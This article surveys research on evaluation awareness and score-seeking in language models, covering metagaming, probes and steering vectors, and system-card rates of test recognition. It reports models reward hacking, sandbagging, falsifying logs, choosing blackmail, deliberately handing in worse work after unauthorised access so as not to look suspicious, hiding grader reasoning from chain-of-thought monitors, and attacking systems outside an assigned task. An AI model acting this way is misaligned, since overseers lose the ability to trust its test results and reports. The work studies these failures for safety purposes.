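# Evaluation awareness as a confound in tests of whether AI models value their score

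## What it means for a model to value its score, and to know it is being tested

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, partly by scoring their outputs. A model may come to pursue its score instead of the task that the score stands for. Tests for this are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that its current input is a test and not ordinary use. A model that pursues its score has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Researchers in this field use "want" and "believe" as shorthand for how a model's behaviour changes with the information it has, without making any claim about experience.

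### How a grader trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a set of unit tests (small automatic checks that a program must pass) or a second model that predicts what people would approve of. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, also counts the scorer in an evaluation and the monitor that watches a deployed model as graders.

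A grader usually measures a stand-in for the intended goal. For example, passing unit tests stands in for working code, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

The training algorithm uses only the attempt and its score. Suppose one model writes a correct sorting function because the user asked for it, and another writes the same function because it predicts that the grader will check for it. Both get full marks, and training strengthens whatever led each model to write the function. As long as the grader scores correctly, a model that values the right answer and a model that values its score behave alike, so training does not favor either.

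An experiment with a simple video game illustrates this ambiguity. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles competently. In their notation, the intended objective R was to get the coin, but the agent behaved as if it were optimising a different reward R′, moving right. R and R′ agree on every training level and differ only when the coin is elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*,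 repeated the experiment and got the same result.

A success rate alone would have hidden this, because it would have looked like partial success. In another version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps.

When the proxy is a direction, developers can vary the training levels so that it no longer matches the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, since running right no longer reliably earned the reward on those levels. This method works poorly when the proxy is the score itself. A model that follows the grader loses no reward on tasks where the grader matches the developer's intention, and where the two differ, training rewards the model for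 following the grader instead of the intention. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that widening the range of training tasks, the standard remedy for a bad proxy, may fail here.

### Score-seeking and its neighbours

Score-seeking, which most papers call "reward-seeking", is the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues make this measurable by treating it as causal sensitivity, or how much the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change and its other beliefs stay the same. They change the beliefs by further training on invented documents, a method called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. For example, a coding model that believes its score depends on certain unit tests may work hard to pass them. If it is a score-seeker, a cue that those tests no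 longer count should lead it to put its effort elsewhere.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a small example. The model was a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, from late in a run that built up the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 without any safety training. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but a block of apparently stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before answering, the checkpoint concluded that it should output an even number, and it answered 4. An intent-aligned model, one that does what its user or developer intends whatever the grader rewards, would have given an odd number.

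Score-seeking can also vary with the setting, so a measurement applies only to the kind of input used to make it. At Anthropic, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated freely on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to give that kind of help by adding a prompt that said its work would be graded and by putting a grader in plain view. Such a prompt changes more than the model's belief about a grader, so the result is only suggestive.

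A model can score highly without being a score-seeker. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues exclude this behaviour because it doesn't require a representation of a grader. The coin agent also falls outside the definition, because it tracks a direction. They acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, because models can represent "reward" or "oversight" more or less fully and in different terms.

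The CoastRunners agent engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. A coding model that habitually marks difficult tests as "skip" is also reward hacking, but it may do this by rote, without considering how its work is scored. Conversely, a score-seeker under a careful grader may never hack anything, because honest work earns the score. Højmark and colleagues expect some overlap between reward hacking and score-seeking, and think that models with sophisticated hacks that carry over to new tasks are more likely to be broad score-seekers.

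### The score as an end and as a means

A terminal score-seeker wants the score, or the grader's approval, for its own sake. An instrumental score-seeker wants it as a means to something else, such as keeping retraining from changing its goals or gaining influence later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins during a training episode. Several different goals could lead the model to collect them. It might value the coins themselves, or it might value anything gold and round, if coins are the only such objects it meets. A terminal score-seeker would collect coins to get the reward. An instrumental score-seeker, which Carlsmith calls a schemer, might care about the number of paperclips over all of time and collect coins because doing well in training serves that goal.

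Strictly, only the terminal kind values its score. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers the instrumental kind, because under oversight both adjust their behaviour to what they believe the grader rewards. Most tests detect only this broader pattern, and transcripts seldom distinguish the two kinds either. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may have wanted the approval of whoever checked, or to avoid the consequences of being caught.

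The difference matters once oversight is no longer effective. An instrumental score-seeker has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can't affect anything it cares about. A terminal score-seeker still values the score and, in the extreme, might try to seize control of the scoring process.

Theoretical arguments don't settle which kind training favours. Carlsmith puts some weight on a counting argument: a huge range of long-term goals would each give a model reason to perform well in training, whereas only a few specific goals lead directly to high reward. But a model with a long-term goal must do extra reasoning to get from that goal to the task at hand. In Carlsmith's toy calculation, a network has at most about 10,000 serial steps for each input, and the extra reasoning takes ten of them, or 0.1% of the computation. The long-term goal could be simpler, but that would save at most 0.0001%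 of the parameters. The comparison favours terminal score-seeking, but Carlsmith says it is unclear how it applies to real systems, and it is weaker if a model can remember its strategy instead of deriving it each time.

A model could also pursue several things other than its score with much the same result in training. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen (2026) calls the wider family "fitness-seekers" and arranges its members along the causal chain from a model's actions to its influence once deployed. A reward-on-the-episode seeker, the classic case, seeks a high score on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. A return-on-the-action seeker pursues only what reinforces the present action, which is its return, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Language models usually receive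 a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return at every step then equals that reward, and these two motives produce identical behaviour. A deployment-influence seeker aims to be the model that does the work after training, and will give up reward to achieve this. Mallen expects this motive to be harder to notice. In an honest test, which truthfully offers a model control over its own reward, a reward-on-the-episode seeker should in theory take the reward, while an influence-seeker would keep its motive hidden.

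### Noticing the test, the grader and the oversight

Noticing a test or a grader is different from valuing the score. Besides evaluation awareness, researchers describe grader awareness, which is a model's representation of a grader that will score its output, whether or not the model acts on it. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) adds the term metagaming for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

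Evaluation awareness and metagaming can occur separately. One of OpenAI's test environments includes an explicit statement that the model is in an evaluation. A model that recognizes this has evaluation awareness, but it is not metagaming, because the information is part of the scenario. A model can also metagame without evaluation awareness, for example by reasoning that it should obey the user because a hidden monitor might catch a violation, without ever considering whether it is in training, in a test or in deployment. During o3's capabilities training, metagaming rose on tests of engineering skill, while the rate of written remarks that the task was an alignment test stayed at zero on those tests.

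A model can be aware of a grader without mentioning it in its text. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. They treat this as evidence of grader awareness, not as a direct measurement of score-seeking. A model can also recognise a test without representing whatever scores it. For example, it could identify a stock ethical dilemma as a test item and still answer as it would answer anyone.

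A model can have any of this awareness without being a score-seeker. A metagaming model can work out what the grader prefers and then ignore it in favour of other values, or act against it. A model can also seek a high score without metagaming, for example by following a scoring rule stated in the prompt's own story.

In practice the phenomena overlap heavily. Across five alignment tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in nearly every sample in which the model wrote of being in an alignment test, and the few exceptions looked like labelling errors. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that researchers studying reasoning during this kind of training first supposed that the model was trying to find out whether someone was testing its alignment, or whether the scenario was real. The model often identified alignment tests correctly, but neither question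 seemed especially salient to it. In their environment, it increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on. Models may therefore recognise tests partly because they attend to scoring.

The chain of thought is the easiest place to look for signs that a model values its score or knows it is being tested, but it is an incomplete record. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. The o3 checkpoints also developed their own terms for oversight, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", and one sample mentioned both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage. In such a case, there may be no clear answer to whether the model thinks it is in a test.

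Evaluation awareness can be a confound, meaning a factor other than the one under test that could produce the same result. For example, a well-known medical classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them, so its correct answers were poor evidence that it could detect the disease. Suppose testers set a user's wishes against a grader's, and the model sides with the user. It may care what the user wants, or it may have recognised the test and worked out that siding with the user earns the higher score. Højmark and colleagues show a hand-picked transcript in which a model gives the second reason for choosing users.

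## How often models recognise tests, and whether it changes what they do

Researchers measure evaluation awareness from a model's behaviour in two main ways. They can show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, which measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked. Or they can let the model work and count how often its written reasoning mentions a test unprompted.

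### Asking the model and counting its remarks

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets, some from published tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Models and people both did better on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools over many steps, than on chats. Agentic set-ups contain more clues, such as directory structures and system configurations.

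A model can have a good AUC and still call nearly all the transcripts tests, because AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks them. A later comparison of methods gave five models only the system prompt and first user message from 976 of the same transcripts, half from benchmarks and half from real use. All the models except GPT-5 Mini labelled most of the real conversations as tests.

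The form of the question also affects the answer. A yes-or-no answer and a probability estimate should reflect the same belief, but in this comparison they often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.16 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking a question can also suggest to a model that it is being tested. In early trials of a question about what the user really wanted, models called about a quarter of the samples tests only because they treated the question as evidence of one. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes raised the possibility that a question about testing was itself a test. A model's answer after a task is therefore weak evidence of what it considered during the task.

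Counting a model's spontaneous remarks about testing avoids suggesting to it that it is being tested, but misses any recognition it doesn't write down. In the same comparison, a judge model searched the five models' reasoning and found so few mentions of testing that the method classed almost every transcript, tests included, as real use. The count also depends on what the judge accepts as a mention, and it requires access to the full reasoning, which outside testers don't always have.

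Training can distort the count further. Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 against their chains of thought in about 7.8% of episodes. Such training may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's work, Hobbhahn (2025) points out that when 20% of samples mention evaluation, testers also have to ask how far they can trust the other 80%.

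### Recognition rates in 2025 and 2026

Apollo first saw unprompted remarks of this kind in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. Later in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them 10 to 15% of the time in Anthropic's behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. Similarity between tests and training material may explain part of the increase. Anthropic found that one set of its honeypots, scenarios that offer a tempting chance to misbehave, closely resembled material from the model's training, and the rate on that set rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training.

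By 2026, models remarked that they were being tested often enough to undermine whole assessments. Apollo saw so many of these remarks in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR, another evaluation organisation, in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

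OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two very different rates of evaluation awareness for the same model. The lower one comes from a deployment simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new last turn while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these trajectories, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so differences between models may affect the last comparison. OpenAI puts more weight on a check in which a judge model saw the original and simulated versions side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

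The rate was higher in Apollo's red-team scenarios, where Astra wrote about evaluation in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and reports that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the newer system card.

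Anthropic reports similar results in its recent system cards. It says verbalised evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 was "significantly higher than in prior models". It describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as significant, and adds that the model does not always verbalise this awareness or reasoning.

For newer Claude models, Anthropic also reports a score that combines recognition with its apparent effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each audit transcript, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the latest figures for transcripts scoring 6 or more, which are 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos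 5.2. The model could have recognised a test in a larger share of transcripts, because these figures leave out recognition that wasn't connected to a choice.

| Model | Setting | What the figure counts | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated Codex work | Awareness in written reasoning | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated Codex work | Awareness in written reasoning | 9.6% | OpenAI |
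| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios, second-highest reasoning setting | Awareness in written reasoning | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, second-highest reasoning setting | Awareness in written reasoning | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, highest reasoning setting | Awareness in written reasoning | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Automated behavioural audit | Internal awareness tied to a choice | 32% | cheema |
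| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automated behavioural audit | Internal awareness tied to a choice | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Automated behavioural audit | Internal awareness tied to a choice | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated behavioural audit | Internal awareness tied to a choice | 43% | cheema |

These figures can be used to compare models in the same setting, but not to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. Astra's rate is more than four times as high in Apollo's scenarios as in routine coding work, so a model's recognition rate means little unless you know which test produced it.

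Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behavior on an OpenAI safety test called Respecting Warnings with their behavior in similar situations from real Codex use. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The rates for real cases are far above the 0.76% in OpenAI's general Codex traffic, probably because the agent had just run into a warning or a restriction, as in many safety tests.

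### How recognition grew during o3's training

The rates may be rising partly because developers train models on tests and the models learn what tests look like, but this can't be the whole explanation. The capabilities training of OpenAI's o3 described earlier included no alignment environments, yet the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during that training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI, who compared checkpoints from early and late in the run, report that newer training runs also increased verbalised metagaming.

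Metagaming rose on both these alignment tests and capability tests, though on the capability tests the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. In the Log Falsification scenario, an agent records values above a permitted limit and may have an incentive to fake them. Metagaming climbed steadily there while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

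The habit also showed in what the model did. Late in training, it searched its working files for a grader more often. Hobbhahn describes it looking for a file called "grader.py" or for a function that scores submissions. This makes sense for a model trained for a long time on automatically scored tasks, where knowing what the scorer checks helps it earn reward. The same habit then leads it to look for a scorer in an alignment test it has never seen.

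A model that looks for a scorer can still misjudge its situation. In one transcript, the model answered wrongly when asked directly whether a prompt was part of its developers' oversight. More metagaming also did not generally improve conduct. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about its own upgrades and then has to give a safety board an honest copy. It reasoned more and more about oversight as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

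OpenAI then put the model through further training, including safety and alignment training, before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied widely between tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
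| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Metagaming hardly changed in Impossible Coding Task, where the model gets a software job it cannot complete and may falsely claim success. Both metagaming and deliberate underperformance increased in Sandbagging QA, where the model learns that a high score will have unwelcome consequences for it.

The Log Falsification result looks like a success, because the model almost stopped both faking logs and writing about graders. Alignment training may have given it a better motive. A model that reports the true values because the log should be accurate doesn't need to work out what a scorer will reward.

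The other possibility is that the model still bases its choice on the scorer but no longer writes this down. Alignment training rewards the honest log whatever the reason behind it, so the model could have changed only its guess about what earns the reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that this change may be easier for a model than learning to reason from the intended principles. Once the answer is settled, the model may not need to write out how it got there. In either case, an observer would see an honest log and no mention of graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two possibilities when it published the result.

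It is more plausible that a newer model would metagame without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra can do much more than its predecessors without any written reasoning, and it has more control over what its chain of thought contains. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling the model that its chain of thought was monitored could make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately. This isn't direct evidence about o3, but a fall in written metagaming would be even harder to interpret in a newer model.

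### Testing for cause by editing the reasoning

The rates matter for safety testing only if recognition affects what models do. Correlations suggesting that it does are easy to find. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in about 6% of runs when it said it was in a test, and in more than half when it said the situation was real. But a model that has already decided to refuse might be more likely to call the scenario fake, so the decision could explain the remark.

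OpenAI's measure of "oversight gaming" has a similar weakness. It counts cases in which a model appears to act on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the test result means. Another model judges this by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI acknowledges that this does not show the reasoning caused the behaviour.

In a study of anti-scheming training by Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach and edited o3's reasoning. They measured covert behaviour, which roughly means hiding or misrepresenting information that matters to a model's users or developers. According to Hobbhahn, covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed passages in which the model had written about being in an evaluation, and decreased when they inserted such passages from its other transcripts into reasoning that had none.

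This design gives much stronger evidence than a correlation because only the reasoning changes and the scenario stays the same, so differences between scenarios can't produce the effect. Inserting the model's own words also keeps the edited reasoning close to what the model might have written anyway.

Removing every mention of evaluation had a statistically clear effect, but it did not turn all honest behaviour into covert behaviour. Hobbhahn offers two possible reasons. The model may be weighing several goals, of which the evaluation is only one, or it may still recognise the test internally after the editors have deleted the words. In that second case, the experiment understates the effect of recognition.

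### Eight models that hardly changed

A later experiment on eight open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public, found much less. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-32b. The researchers used four benchmarks of 500 items each: harmful requests, scenarios in which misaligned behaviour would be useful to the model, moral dilemmas, and political statements. They then compared the answers to the same prompt with and without verbalised evaluation awareness, in three ways:

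- They ran every prompt ten times and compared the runs in which the model happened to mention evaluation with those in which it did not.
- They inserted a sentence about evaluation into reasoning that had none, either at the very start or about a third of the way through. As a control, they inserted a sentence of general self-reflection at the same place.
- They cut reasoning off just before its first mention of evaluation and had the model continue until it produced a version without one. In the control, they cut it off just after the mention.

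The controls matter because any interference with a chain of thought might change the answer. The researchers measured the changes with Cohen's ω, an effect size for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Inserting awareness a third of the way through had an effect of at most 0.06 on every benchmark, and removing it had an effect of at most 0.12. Spontaneous awareness was associated with shifts of at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on the harmful requests, with ω no higher than 0.31. The alignment benchmark showed little or no change for any model or method.

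When the sentence came at the very start of the reasoning, however, answers on the political benchmark moved towards neutrality by 11.3 percentage points, with an ω of 0.27. The same kind of sentence a third of the way through gave an ω of 0.01. The researchers infer that models settle on an answer early, and that later remarks about evaluation mostly accompany a choice already made. In the removal experiment, models kept writing new remarks about evaluation after the cut, often until the researchers reached their limit of 20 attempts. This suggests that the models still recognised the test after the original remarks were deleted.

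### Why both results can hold

The two experiments differed greatly in how much bad behaviour recognition could change. The open-weight models had already been through safety training and seldom gave harmful or misaligned answers on these benchmarks, so even a strong effect would have been hard to detect. Apollo and OpenAI chose scenarios that draw out covert behaviour. In Log Falsification, for example, the late o3 checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of samples. The flat result on the alignment benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what recognition does in scenarios that strongly encourage misbehaviour.

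The inserted text also differed. The open-weight experiment used a few general sentences about evaluation, whereas Schoen and colleagues used passages from the model's own reasoning, which could include thoughts about what the evaluator was looking for. A model that recognises only that it is being tested still has to work out which answer would pass.

Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the model it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Its performance rose substantially when they told it the evaluation's correct objective and fell substantially when they told it a wrong one.

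Their observational figures fit this result. According to Infobae, models respected the warning in 46.1% of test attempts. The rate was 61.3% when they had correctly inferred the test's objective, but only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. In the latter case, the models presumably took the warning for a planted instruction and ignored it. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen suggest that what the models thought the test was measuring may explain the gap. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so the test was of some use for comparing models.

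Effects in opposite directions can also cancel in an average. In the open-weight experiment, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 percentage points towards left-leaning answers on the political benchmark, while the other models that moved became more neutral, and neither change was visible in the pooled result. The same could happen within one safety test if a model guesses the test's purpose correctly in half the samples and wrongly in the other half.

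A null result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a honeypot prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.1's rate of cheating fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%, but Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one added line in one environment. The line also hints at what the test measures, so it gives the model more information than the bare announcement that made no difference in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

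For the newest models, developers usually publish how often the models recognise tests, but not an experiment of this kind on the effects. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving almost no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has much higher evaluation awareness than its predecessors. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's safety report, finds evidence both for and against an effect on the report's results.

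In the simulated Codex work, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether evaluation awareness explained the difference, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had written about evaluation, and the reduction was then about 57%. Written awareness therefore doesn't account for Astra's better record in that simulation, though the check can't rule out recognition that neither model wrote down.

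Recognition could also make a model behave worse in a test than it would outside. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside its task. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. However, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going outside their permitted scope.

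## Detecting and steering a model's internal sense of being tested

A model can get better at recognizing tests while writing about them less often. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

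Researchers therefore also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, on these numbers to detect signs that the model has recognised a test. They can also steer the model by changing the numbers, to see whether its behaviour changes.

### Building a probe from paired prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token. Probing relies on the assumption that some properties of the text correspond to directions in this space of numbers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use a simple recipe from earlier work by Hua and colleagues:

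1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test. One prompt might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and its partner "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Heidari and colleagues use 16 pairs.
2. Run each prompt x through the model and record a(x), the activations at a chosen layer for the last token.
3. Subtract each evaluation prompt's activations from its partner's and average the results: v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]. Here xᵢ⁺ is the deployment prompt, xᵢ⁻ is the evaluation prompt and n is the number of pairs. Dividing by the length of v gives the direction v̂ = v / ‖v‖.
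4. Score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction: s(x) = a(x) · v̂. A high score means the prompt looks like deployment, and a low score means it looks like a test.
5. Check the scores on prompts that played no part in steps 1 to 3.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and two deployment prompts gave (3, 1) and (4, 5) while their evaluation partners gave (1, 1) and (2, 5). Both differences would be (2, 0), so v̂ would be (1, 0). The second number might track the topic, which both prompts in a pair share, so it cancels out. A new prompt with activations (1.5, 7) would score 1.5.

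Researchers also need a threshold to sort prompts into two classes. They often choose the one that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of the two classes that the probe sorts correctly. Researchers also need labelled examples to check which end of the scale means "test". *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) warns against reading the sign of a score naively when a probe is built from one set of tokens and applied to another.

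### Turning the direction into a steering vector

A probe can show that information about testing is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test this, researchers add the same direction to the activations while the model is working:

a′ = a + α m v̂

Here m is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. With the signs above, a positive α pushes the model towards deployment and a negative α pushes it towards evaluation. The prompt stays the same, so any consistent change in behaviour comes from the added vector. If α is too large, the model breaks down; at some settings, Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from Qwen3-32B.

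### The probe study on Llama-3.3-70B

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied both methods to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They trained probes on six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers. For their main experiments, they chose a probe trained on pairs of texts that asked the same question, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, and answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. They took the activations from the answer.

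On a separate dataset of prompts labelled as testing or deployment, this probe had an AUC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only prompt length or the number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues had picked the best layer using the same dataset, which gives the probe some advantage over these baselines. The probe also misclassified many prompts, with a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.86, according to Nguyen's poster *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*.

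Nguyen and colleagues then used the probe to check whether prompts from four tests of deception looked authentic. The probe classed 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading test as test-like, 94.2% in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 80.59% in a role-playing test and 37.04% in one called AI Liar. They suggest that AI Liar looked more authentic because its entries are short and resemble real situations. They conclude that current deception tests may already look artificial to models.

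However, the probe may have picked up something other than artificiality. Some of the material was scripted conversations, and those with deceptive actions tended to look more test-like than the honest ones. Prompts with structured formatting also tended to score as tests, as did some mathematics questions from real users.

Nguyen and colleagues gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, of which it normally answered 58.6% correctly. When they instructed it to underperform, its accuracy fell to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the difference, or about two percentage points, whereas adding a line about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many components that people can label. The best feature recovered 25%, but one for Japanese emoticons recovered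 about 21%, so a change in behaviour under steering doesn't show that the vector's label is right.

### Does the probe detect a test or a format?

Benchmark questions tend to have numbered options and fixed templates, while people write to chatbots more loosely, so a probe could tell tests from ordinary requests by format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this possibility with a 2×2 design that varied a prompt's purpose and format independently.

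The benchmark questions came from three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the casual requests came from real ChatGPT conversations. For the other two cells, Devbunova had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark items, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in casual form. She trained the standard probe only on ordinary benchmark questions and casual requests of matched length. She trained a second probe on all four cells, so that format no longer predicted whether a prompt was a test. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as evaluation at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

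| Prompts | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Openings from a dialogue benchmark | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the prompts' format almost perfectly and did not depend on where the prompts came from. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed it. Some rewritten items accidentally included answers, but removing those answers raised the rate of "evaluation" labels from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers couldn't explain the result.

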